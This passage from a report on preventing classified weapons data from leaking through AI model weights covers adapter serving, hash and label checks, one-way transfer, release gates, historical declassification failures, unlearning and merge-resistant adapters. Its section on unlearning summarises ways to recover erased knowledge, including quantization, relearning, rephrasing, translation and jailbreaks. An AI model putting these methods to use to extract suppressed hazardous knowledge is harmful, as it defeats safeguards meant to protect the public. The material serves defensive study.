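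The case shows that one company offered private fine-tuned models through the same service as its public ones, and that a single key was enough to reach them through this employee's account. Someone with the key didn't need any error in names, caches or routing. Checking the employee's clearance would not have helped either if the service treated anyone with the key as the employee. The case provides no evidence that anyone served weights trained on classified data, and KrebsOnSecurity did not report that an outsider had copied any weights.

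### Why the error is likelier inside classified systems

A public server can load a classified adapter only if an earlier failure has given it access to the file. Otherwise, a mistyped adapter name will either cause an error or load the wrong public adapter.

A server on a classified network might legitimately hold one adapter trained on Restricted Data, another on satellite intelligence and a third on ordinary Secret reports, each for a different group of users. Any mistake that could load the wrong adapter on a public server could then show one group another group's information. Aalok Mehta described a similar danger when the Pentagon's training plans became public.

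The safest arrangement would be a separate server for each compartment, but it gives up the memory savings that make adapters attractive. Ten compartments would need ten copies of the base model. At two bytes per weight, those copies would take 140 gigabytes for a model with 7 billion weights and 20 terabytes for one with a trillion. Laboratories with limited computing will therefore be tempted to share servers, and a reasonable compromise is to share a server only among adapters with the same label.

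The list of available models may be sensitive on a shared server. vLLM can show a user each adapter's name, its base model and the location of its files. A name such as "grok-spacex" reveals that a project exists, and a descriptive name for a weapons adapter could do the same. The server should show users only the entries they are cleared to use.

### Checks before and after an adapter loads

Weapons laboratories publish little about how they serve models, so the following controls are based on errors possible in commercial software, not on descriptions of classified practice. The first is to load adapters by hash. An approved list gives the hash of the file behind each name, and the server hashes each file before loading it and refuses any that doesn't match. Hashing a 17-megabyte adapter at one gigabyte a second takes about 0.02 seconds. The server should load the same copy that it hashed,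 so that nobody can replace the file between the check and the loading. If the server also labels cached values with the adapter's hash, it won't reuse the old adapter's values after the adapter is replaced.

The check has to cover the base model, settings and code as well as the adapter. Debian's *CVE-2026-47155* reports that before version 0.22.0, operators who set vLLM to load one reviewed version of a model could still get unreviewed code, settings and some additional weights. OSV's *CVE-2026-47155* (2026), an entry in a public database of software flaws, rates this one medium, at 6.5 out of 10. Neither entry lists adapters among the affected files, but the flaw shows why operators who specify a version should still verify what the server loaded.

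The second control compares labels. When an adapter loads, the server should refuse it if its label is missing or exceeds the level and compartments officials have approved the server for. For each request, the server should combine the labels of the base model and the adapter, using the same rule as for merges, and check that the user is cleared for the result. The table shows the decisions for a server approved for Secret Restricted Data.

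| User's clearance | Base | Adapter | Combined label | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Secret, without Restricted Data | B0 | A1 | Unclassified | Allow |
| Secret, without Restricted Data | B0 | A2 | Secret, Restricted Data | Refuse |
| Secret, without Restricted Data | M2 | A1 | Secret, Restricted Data | Refuse |
| Secret, with Restricted Data | B0 | A2 | Secret, Restricted Data | Allow |

A request for an adapter in vLLM has fields for a name, an ID, a path and a base model, but none for a hash or a classification label. A laboratory would have to build checks for both into the server or into a program between the server and its users. That program should identify the person by something harder to copy than an API key, such as a smart card, and should look up the person's clearance in the laboratory's own records.

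If the laboratory encrypts each classified adapter when it is made and keeps the decryption keys only on the classified network, a public server that receives the file by mistake cannot load it. Separate keys for each compartment would extend this protection inside the network, because a server would receive only the keys for adapters it may hold. A server must still decrypt the weights in memory to run them, though, and encryption does not help if someone merges a decrypted adapter into another model and saves the result unencrypted.

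The last control is a log of every load, with the time, the server, the hashes of the base model and adapter, and the person or program that requested it. The server should also record which hashes produced each answer, since the same name may refer to different weights on different days. If an investigator then finds that a classified adapter was served under the wrong name for a month, they can use these records to identify everyone who received an answer from that adapter.

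A log of hashes and server names contains no conversation text, so it would also let engineers trace a fault without reading conversations. Anthropic's privacy rules limited its engineers' access to users' messages, which slowed its investigation. On a classified network, the log would still need protection because it would show who was using which adapter.

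## Is physical separation enough, and what happens when a check fails?

A laboratory can avoid many of these problems by never letting trained weights leave the classified network. The developer sends in a copy of its public model, and the laboratory trains the copy there. A data diode can enforce one-way transfer in hardware. It is a network link with a transmitter at one end and only a receiver at the other, so files can reach the classified side but nothing can return along the same line.

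### The case for one-way transfer

With one-way transfer, developers on the public side can build models only from what is already there. If that side starts with no classified data, no public model can acquire a classified ancestor, even if the lineage records are wrong. An engineer on the classified network could leave an adapter out of a merge recipe or give two files the same name without affecting the public models. Nobody has to detect a diluted adapter or judge what an untested model might disclose.

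Physical separation means repeating work. When the developer publishes a better base model, the laboratory has to bring it in and train its adapters again, because the old ones don't fit. What engineers learn while training on the classified side also stays there. For small adapters the extra work is modest, and a laboratory whose own staff are the only users has little reason to bring weights back to the unclassified side. Separation should be the default for any training on weapons data. The Pentagon's plan to train copies of commercial models in an accredited data centre would start with this separation.

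### What separation leaves uncovered

Public training data may already contain classified documents, because these sometimes end up in public archives.

Separation also doesn't address differences in clearance among users inside the classified network, which was Aalok Mehta's main worry, according to Engadget. Brian Raymond, a former CIA analyst, made the same point to Fortune (2026). An analyst who covers Iraq should not see covert source reports on Chinese military technology, but an assistant trained on both subjects could answer questions about either. Raymond now heads Unstructured, a company that sells AI infrastructure to government, so he has a commercial interest in how agencies solve this. The remedy is to train a separate model or adapter for each compartment and serve them with the clearance checks described earlier.

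People will also want to bring things back. A laboratory might ask to release a model after review, send the developer a bug report with sample answers, or share test scores. These differ enormously in how much information they can hold. Twenty scores, each reported to three digits, hold at most about 200 bits, while the rank-16 adapter from the earlier examples holds about 134 million. A reviewer can read a page of scores in a minute but cannot read an adapter. Even a small transfer isn't automatically safe, because a secret dimension might fit in three digits.

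Contractors may work on both the classified and public models. Even one company engineer with access to the Pentagon's training environment could work on the classified model in the morning and the public one in the afternoon, and carry over a training recipe that works well only because of something in the classified data. The company could forbid staff from working on both models at once, but one model would then lose some of the company's most experienced people.

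Contractors can also lose track of what they hold. GAO, the audit office of the US Congress, could not locate 18 of 96 sampled items of Air Force equipment at one contractor's site and 58 of 104 at another. The Air Force's inventory system for this equipment has no serial numbers, so staff can't tell which of several identical items a contractor has returned. These were ordinary items, such as a torque adapter, and the figures are weak evidence of how contractors treat secrets. But a company that listed its copies of a classified model only by name would have the same difficulty telling them apart.

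The U.S. Air Force's *Nuclear Weapons-Related Materiel (NWRM) Management* (2024) sets much stricter rules for nuclear weapon parts. Contracts must require serial-number checks whenever parts arrive or leave. The contractor must get approval before moving a part and update the government's records within 24 hours. A list of the parts at each site includes the name of the person who signed for each one. An agency could write similar terms into a contract for training on classified data, with a hash in place of the serial number.

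### A release gate, step by step

Any weights that leave should pass through a release gate, whether they come from the classified side after review or from the developer's public side. Laboratories publish little about such procedures, so the one proposed here combines the controls already described with rules for handling weapon parts.

1. **Check that the record is complete.** A program follows every parent link and stops the release if a record is missing or an input has no label. It also stops if the computed label is above Unclassified and nobody has declassified that exact file.
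2. **Compare the sources with the allowlist.** The program applies the allowlist rule described earlier to every branch of the history.
3. **Hash the files.** The program hashes the files in the outgoing folder, not the copies in the model store, and compares them with the signed manifest. After publication, someone downloads the public copy and hashes it again.
4. **Compare the weights.** The program subtracts the public parts listed in the record and stops if anything unexplained remains. Cleared staff also search a copy of the release for known classified adapters, and an inconclusive result counts as a fail.
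5. **Get two signatures.** One signer comes from the team that made the model and the other from outside it.

Nuclear weapons crews have long worked in pairs. According to the U.S. Air Force's *Air Force Instruction 91-104 (Two-Person Concept)* (2013), the purpose is to ensure that "a lone individual cannot perform an incorrect act" on a weapon. Air Force safety rules also require both people to be able to detect incorrect procedures in the task. By the same standard, a second signer who can't read a merge recipe adds very little protection. Each signer should also run the checks separately, because two people who read the same result are relying on the same run of the program.

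The table shows how the automatic steps would handle four mistakes in the eight-artifact family, in which A2 is the adapter trained on Restricted Data.

| Mistake | Record and allowlist | Hash check | Weight comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
| Someone puts A2 in the outgoing folder instead of A1 | Pass | Stop | Stop |
| M2's record leaves out A2 | Pass | Pass | Stop |
| A3's record names B0 as its base instead of Q, and the team releases P | Pass | Pass | Pass |
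| A1's "public" dataset contains a misfiled weapons report | Pass | Pass | Pass |

P passes the check because its listed parts, B0, A1 and A3, account for all its weights. Automatic records would prevent that error. To find the misfiled report, the developer would need someone with clearance who suspected the subject and searched the dataset or questioned the model. The signers would probably approve both releases.

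### Three checks or one

Suppose that each of three checks misses 5 per cent of contaminated models. If their errors are unrelated, the chance that all three miss the same model is

0.05 × 0.05 × 0.05 = 0.000125, or 1 in 8,000

Suppose instead that all three checks rely on the same lineage record, and that the record is wrong for 5 per cent of contaminated models. The checks then miss the same models, and 1 in 20 gets through, which is 400 times as many. If five contaminated models a year reached the gate, the developer could expect one escape every 1,600 years with independent checks and one every four years with the shared record.

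A real gate probably falls somewhere between these cases. Let the shared record be wrong for 1 per cent of contaminated models, and let the checks make unrelated 5 per cent errors on the rest. The chance of an escape is

0.01 + 0.99 × 0.000125 ≈ 0.0101, or about 1 in 99

Almost all of that comes from the shared record. A fourth check that misses 5 per cent of contaminated models but uses the same record would leave the figure at about 1 in 100. A check that misses half of them but doesn't use the record would cut it to about 1 in 200. A gate therefore benefits more from a mediocre test that uses different evidence than from another good test that uses the same evidence. The search for known classified adapters is the best candidate in the gate above, because it doesn't use the release's own record. Subtracting the listed public parts does use the record, although it can reveal what the record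 leaves out.

Security controls can share a weakness in the same way. The Pentagon's AI cybersecurity guide allows a model to inherit protections from the computers it runs on, and the department advises the whole security team to pay attention to what each model inherits. This means each team doesn't have to build its own access controls, but a fault in the shared layer affects every model that runs on it.

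### Restricted Data in declassified records

The Energy Department has measured how often other agencies' declassification reviews failed. In 1999 its staff began rereading records that those agencies had declassified and placed in the National Archives. According to *DOE Reports on Inadvertent Disclosures of Classified Info* (Aftergood, 2006), they had reviewed 204 million pages by 2006 and found 2,766 documents that still contained classified information, at a cost of nearly $22 million. That is almost $8,000 for each document found.

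The Department of Energy's *Twenty-Fifth Report on Inadvertent Releases of Restricted Data and Formerly Restricted Data* (2007) describes one batch. In 4,031,160 pages, reviewers found 515 documents with 1,193 pages of Restricted Data or Formerly Restricted Data. The documents dated from 1950 to 1966 and came from the State Department and the Army. Some concerned the dimensions of fissile material and the design of detonation systems. The Department of Energy considered these old designs valuable to a country seeking its first weapon because they are often simpler than later ones.

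Reviewers found faulty markings on 307 of the 515 documents, and the department suggested that these may have contributed to the releases. They recorded no such fault on the other 208, which agencies released anyway. Even a correct label protects a document only if the reviewer acts on it. One advantage of releasing models rather than paper documents is that a program can refuse a file every time its label bars release.

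The error rate also varied greatly between batches. The 2007 report found weapons data on about one page in 3,400. An August 2006 report found 736 such pages in about 465,000, or one in 630. In a batch of 2,591,400 pages of microfilm, the Department of Energy found nine, or one in 288,000. Similarly, a release gate's miss rate measured on one kind of model may not apply to another.

This variation gives some support to exemptions for low-risk material. Since October 1998, US law has required agencies to review records page by page before declassifying them, but exempts records that the official plan rates as "highly unlikely" to contain nuclear weapons data, according to PolicyRisk's unofficial summary of the statute. Burr of the National Security Archive, whose figures Aftergood used, argued that better guidelines would have let the reviewers concentrate on truly sensitive information. A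 developer could similarly exempt small changes to public models from the slowest checks, if testers first sampled enough of those releases to know that errors are rare.

The comparison holds for the earlier stages of release, where people classify documents and approve datasets. A developer who bought scans of such archives could train a public model on Restricted Data even if all its records were in order. The comparison is weaker for finished weights, because reviewers could read the pages and recognise what they found, and the department could withdraw all 515 documents from public access. Neither is possible with a model that strangers have downloaded. The counts include only the errors that the second review caught.

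### Missile parts in place of batteries

In August 2006, a military depot in Utah began shipping what its staff believed were four helicopter batteries to Taiwan. The boxes contained four classified assemblies from the nose of the Minuteman III nuclear missile. Donald, a US Navy admiral who led the inquiry for the Secretary of Defense, reported in *Investigation into the Shipment of Sensitive Missile Components to Taiwan* (2008) that the parts remained under Taiwanese military control for about 17 months.

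He found that the Air Force and the Defense Logistics Agency had relied solely on the supply system to track the parts, and that staff were not following its procedures. Contractor staff who received goods at the depot did not always open containers that lacked the required markings. The warehouse also kept items in packaging with labels unrelated to the contents. Once a part was misidentified, everyone who later stored, issued or shipped it relied on that identification, so their checks were not independent.

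The Air Force secretary acknowledged that the parts did not even resemble the batteries Taiwan had ordered, the Arms Control Association reported. Opening a box would have caught the mistake. Nobody can recognise a classified adapter by opening its file, so the hash check has to identify it.

The Defense Logistics Agency received a report of the discrepancy in January 2007 and did not resolve it until March 2008. In the meantime, it authorised disposal of the items without identifying them. The search that followed found another assembly of the same kind in unclassified storage, listed as a different battery. The Air Force could not say exactly how many of these assemblies existed, because its records of how many it had made, used and discarded were incomplete. An audit months after the shipment had already found that 20 of 21 sampled types of missile component were not properly accounted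 for, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Inspectors Had Concerns*. A developer who finds one mislabelled model should likewise assume there are others.

New rules followed in October 2008, in the Department of Defense's *Nuclear Weapons-Related Materiel (NWRM)* (2008). Most have a fairly close equivalent for weights.

| Rule for missile parts | Equivalent for weights |
|---|---|
| Track every item by serial number | Identify every artifact by hash |
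| A qualified person verifies the contents before anyone closes the package | Hash the outgoing files just before upload |
| The recipient acknowledges receipt within 2 hours in the United States, or 8 hours abroad | Download the published copy and hash it |
| The recipient reports a mismatch within 24 hours, and the sender has 24 hours to respond | Set the same deadlines for an unexplained hash |
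| Staff count every item at least twice a year | Search the model store for files without records |
| An admiral, general or senior executive approves any correction to the inventory | Require senior approval to change a lineage record |

A later Air Force rule, in the 2024 manual, bars staff from putting a nuclear weapon part into an upgrade kit if the part would lose its own stock number and appear only under the kit's. An adapter loses its separate identity in a similar way when someone merges it into a model and keeps only the merged file's name.

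Recent evidence is consistent with the idea that serial numbers help. The DoW Inspector General (2026), the watchdog for what is now called the Department of War, examined a later air shipment to Taiwan. Staff met every packaging and accountability requirement for the M16 rifles, which have serial numbers, but did not properly package, label or account for equipment in the shipment without serial numbers. Rifles probably get more attention for other reasons too, so serial numbers may not explain the whole difference.

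The comparison fails because a count would reveal four missing missile parts but not a copied weights file, since the original stays in place. A twice-yearly audit can find classified models that nobody recorded, but the laboratory needs logs of every read and transfer to show that a copy has left. The United States also got the missile parts back, whereas a copied file may not be recoverable.

### A model published before its test

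The closest public case involving weights, though not secrets, is WizardLM-2, a family of open-weight language models that a Microsoft team published in April 2024 and withdrew within about a day. The team said it had accidentally missed a toxicity test that the company required before release. By the time of the withdrawal, other people had downloaded the files, and they put copies back online.

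This case resembles a contaminated release in its medium and in how quickly copies spread. But here the team skipped a check, whereas a model with a false lineage record could pass every check. The consequences were also milder, since a team that has missed a toxicity test can run it a week later and may find nothing wrong. Still, the error was so simple that a developer should use a program to block the upload if the toxicity result or second signature is missing, because a written checklist depends on someone remembering to open it.

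### What to do after a spill

If the contaminated model is available only through a website or online service, the operator can switch it off at once and should then use the server logs to trace who received its answers. The spill is limited to those answers and any copies of them.

A developer cannot recall weights that people have downloaded. It can delete its own copy and ask hosting sites to remove others, but people keep files offline, and a hash search finds only exact copies. A public request to delete the model would also alert everyone who has a copy. The Energy Department's reports on archives partly solve this problem by publishing totals and types of information and identifying the releases only in a classified appendix. This approach is harder to use for models because anyone can see which popular model has disappeared.

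The developer also has to stop using the contaminated model's descendants. The lineage record lists them, and it shows the last clean ancestor, the latest artifact in the history that the error did not affect. How much work this saves depends on where the error happened:

- If the team released M2 by mistake when it meant to release M1, M1 is clean and the team can publish it the same day.
- If A1's public dataset contained a weapons report, the error affects A1 and its descendants M1, M2, Q, A3 and P. The last clean ancestor is B0, so the team has to remove the report, train A1 again and repeat the later steps.
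- If the report was in the data for B0, the developer has to go back to a checkpoint from before the model read it.

Suppose training B0 took 100,000 steps, the developer saved a checkpoint every 1,000 steps, and the model trained on the report only at step 62,300. The developer can resume from step 62,000 and repeat the last 38 per cent of the run without the report. One hundred checkpoints of 14 gigabytes each take 1.4 terabytes, which costs little to store compared with the computing they could save. But the developer also needs a log of which documents the model trained on at each step, including any duplicates of the report. Without the log, the developer can't tell which checkpoints are clean and would have to start again from random weights.

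### Could unlearning replace rebuilding?

Unlearning is further training meant to make a model forget particular information while keeping its other abilities. It would be attractive for a large base model because repeating even 38 per cent of a long training run may cost many millions of dollars. Developers already use it to make models output less private or copyrighted text. Researchers usually test it by teaching a model facts about a set of authors and then trying to erase some of those facts, or by trying to erase the hazardous knowledge that WMDP measures.

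*On the Recoverability of Private Information Unlearning in Large Language Models* (2026) reviews studies in which researchers recovered information that unlearning had supposedly erased. In one 2025 study, quantizing the model, which stores its weights at lower precision, brought some of it back. A plausible reason is that unlearning often changes each weight only slightly. If it moves a weight from 0.83 to 0.79 and the quantized format stores values in steps of 0.1, both round to 0.8 and the change disappears. People who download open models routinely quantize them, so they could undo the unlearning without meaning to.

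In other studies, two of them from 2025, researchers recovered erased knowledge by retraining the model on a little related material, or on part of the material it was supposed to forget. An adversary could try the first method using public papers on the same physics. A 2024 study of model editing, which changes specific stored facts, found that researchers could still extract deleted facts from the model's internal calculations even when its answers no longer included them.

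Simpler methods can also draw forgotten information out of a model. *Rethinking Benign Relearning* (2026) cites earlier work in which researchers did this by rephrasing the question, translating it into another language or adding a jailbreak, a prompt designed to get round a model's refusals. An examiner who asked each question once, in English, could therefore pass a model that still held the answer.

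These experiments used open models and public or invented facts, and a better method may appear, but two other problems would remain. Most unlearning methods train on the material to be forgotten. Under the labelling rule, both the contaminated model and the classified report are therefore inputs, and the unlearned model inherits their label. The developer would have to do the work on a classified network, then ask the Energy Department to review the result before bringing it back. If the original weights had already leaked, publishing the unlearned version would let anyone subtract one set of weights from the other, and the difference would point to the part of the model that the developer had tried to remove.

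Rebuilding from a clean ancestor avoids all of this, because the new model is never trained on the report. Unlearning isn't good enough evidence for a release, but it may still be useful for a model that stays on a classified network, as an extra barrier between one compartment's facts and another compartment's users.

### Keeping sensitive training in a removable part

A developer can plan for removal before training begins. An unmerged adapter already allows this, since deleting its file leaves the base model unchanged. Removal is harder when several laboratories want to use their knowledge together and combine it by averaging, as Sandia, Los Alamos and Livermore did.

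Shi, Bhagia and colleagues (2025), in *FlexOlmo*, describe a way to combine knowledge without mixing the weights. FlexOlmo is a mixture-of-experts model, in which a router decides which of several modules should process each word piece. Training has three main stages:

1. The developers train a public model on public data.
2. Each data owner copies the public model's feed-forward matrices and trains only the copy, on its own data. The public module and the attention matrices stay frozen, so the new module learns to work alongside them.
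3. Someone puts all the modules into one model. Each module brings its own row of the router's matrix, so the owners don't need to train together.

The output is a weighted sum of the chosen modules' outputs. If the router gives the public module a share of 0.27 and a weapons module 0.73 for one word piece, and their outputs are 1.0 and 2.0, the result is 0.27 × 1.0 + 0.73 × 2.0 = 1.73. If the operator deletes the weapons module and its router row, the public module gets the whole share and the output is 1.0, the same as if nobody had trained the weapons module. A release gate can confirm the removal by hashing the remaining matrices and comparing the hashes with those of the original public model, so nobody has to judge how much the weights still retain.

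Shi and colleagues report that the combined model improved on the public one by an average of 41 per cent across 31 tasks, and beat earlier merging methods by 10.1 per cent. Their seven "closed" datasets were public collections of news, code, Reddit posts and other text that stood in for private data, so the results show that the modules are useful but not how well they would protect secret data. An operator can switch modules on or off for each user, so the design could also serve readers with different clearances. Switching modules this way would bring back the serving errors described earlier, with modules in place of adapters.

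An optional step for improving the router would weaken the guarantee. A data owner can train a classifier to pick public documents that resemble its closed data, and the developers then adjust every router row, including the public row, on those documents. Because the closed data affects which documents are picked, the rows left after a module is removed could still reflect that data. A laboratory should skip this step or restore the earlier rows before a release. It should also treat a module's own router row as classified, because the row starts as an average of numerical summaries of the module's training documents.

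The guarantee also depends on keeping the parts separate. If someone fine-tunes the whole model with the weapons module in place, or trains another model on its answers, deleting the module no longer removes everything that came from the classified data.

### Adapters that resist merging

Some researchers have tried to make models that work normally alone but fail when someone merges them. *Model Unmerging* (2025) distinguishes such protection from methods that let an owner detect a merge afterwards. The usual approach is to reorder a model's hidden units, which leaves its answers unchanged. Suppose two units have values 1 and 5 in the public model, and the protected model stores them in the order 5 and 1. Averaging them gives 3 and 3, which matches neither model. One method computes the order that differs most from the original.

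These methods transform the full set of weights, so they can't protect an adapter released alone, according to *Making Models Unmergeable via Scaling-Sensitive Loss Landscape* (2026). That paper proposes making models resistant to merging during fine-tuning, which also works for adapters. MergeGuard, described in *Defending Unauthorized Model Merging via Dual-Stage Weight Protection* (2025), first trains the model to spread its important information across more weights. It then alters selected weights so that merging produces a damaged model.

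A weapons laboratory could use such an adapter as an alarm. Ordinary tests may not reveal that someone has merged a classified adapter into a public model, but a developer would notice if the merged model's scores collapsed. The alarm might not work at a coefficient of 0.01, when the adapter changes the model too little to visibly lower its scores. A method based on scaling might also fail if someone added the adapter at full strength, because the adapter was trained to work at that setting.

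The protection makes the merged model useless but does not remove the classified information. The merged file inherits the adapter's label, and anyone with the public base can still subtract it from the file. The protection does nothing if someone uploads the adapter itself, which works normally on its own base. Rearranging the weights would also make it harder for the laboratory to compare them with the public base, so staff should keep the unprotected original on the classified network and put both versions' hashes in the same lineage record.
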